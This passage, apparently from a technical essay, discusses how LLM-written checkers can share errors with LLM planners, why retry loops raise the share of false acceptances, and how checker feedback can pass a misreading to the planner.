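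Data from outside the model can catch errors that every model shares, but only if it includes cases where the right and wrong readings give different verdicts. The faulty Friday checker gives the right verdict on a Thursday train and a Saturday train, so only a Friday train exposes the fault. The checker that counts hyphens likewise gives the right verdict on a number without hyphens. A large set of known good and bad plans can therefore miss a misreading if both readings give the same verdict on every plan in the set.

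Answers from an outside source also reflect interpretations. Two of the 15 conditions in the radar problem can be programmed with either of two angles that add up to a full circle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. Some programs failed in those cases only because the reference program used the other angle.

Disagreement among models can help find awkward cases. Several models write checkers for the same request, a program runs them all on the same plans, and a person looks at the plans on which the verdicts differ. In the radar experiments, this would have exposed every failure. At most eight of the 27 students' programs failed on the same input, and 27 of the 48 agents' programs never failed, so whenever a program failed, others gave the correct answer. Even in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models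 was right on 98.4% of the questions. By these figures, some model had the right answer in about nine tenths of the cases that the majority got wrong, so a person looking at disagreements would have seen those cases.

### Revising a plan until it passes

A checker that shares some of the planner's errors does more harm in a retry loop, because the loop keeps sampling until a plan passes, and bad plans with the shared errors pass more easily than other bad plans. The checker described earlier misses 5% of ordinary bad plans and 60% of those with a shared misreading. If a tenth of bad plans contain the misreading, then out of 1,000 bad plans the checker accepts 45 ordinary ones and 60 with the misreading. The misreading therefore accounts for 10% of the bad plans proposed but 57% of those accepted.

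The number of rejections before a plan passes is therefore informative. In another invented example, the planner again has an 80% chance of producing a good plan for half the requests and no chance for the rest. The checker accepts every good plan and 10.5% of bad ones, and each try is independent.

| Try on which the checker first accepts a plan | Share of those plans that are right |
|---|---|
| First | 86% |
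| Second | 59% |
| Third | 23% |
| Fifth | 1% |

By the fifth try, the planner has solved almost all the requests it can solve, so nearly every plan that passes then is a false acceptance. Real tries aren't independent, and useful feedback would make late successes more common. A system should still record how many tries a plan took, and perhaps treat one that passed on the first try differently from one that passed on the tenth.

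Detailed feedback can also give the planner a misreading it didn't have. Suppose one model correctly proposes the ISBN "1-234-56789-X", but a checker written by another model counts the hyphens as characters. The checker rejects the ISBN as 13 characters long and reports that it must have ten. The first model then shortens it to "1-234-5678", which passes. The two models first read the requirement differently, which gave the system the independence it needed, but the feedback led the planner to adopt the checker's misreading.

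A checker that replied only "pass" or "fail" would give the planner less of its own interpretation, but such feedback can also be less useful, as it was for GPT-4 in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld test. A compromise is to keep one checker, preferably from another model family, out of the revision loop and run it once on the final plan. If it rejects the plan, the system sends the case to a person. Asking for another revision would make this checker part of the loop, and the planner would start to fit its plans to what it misses as well.
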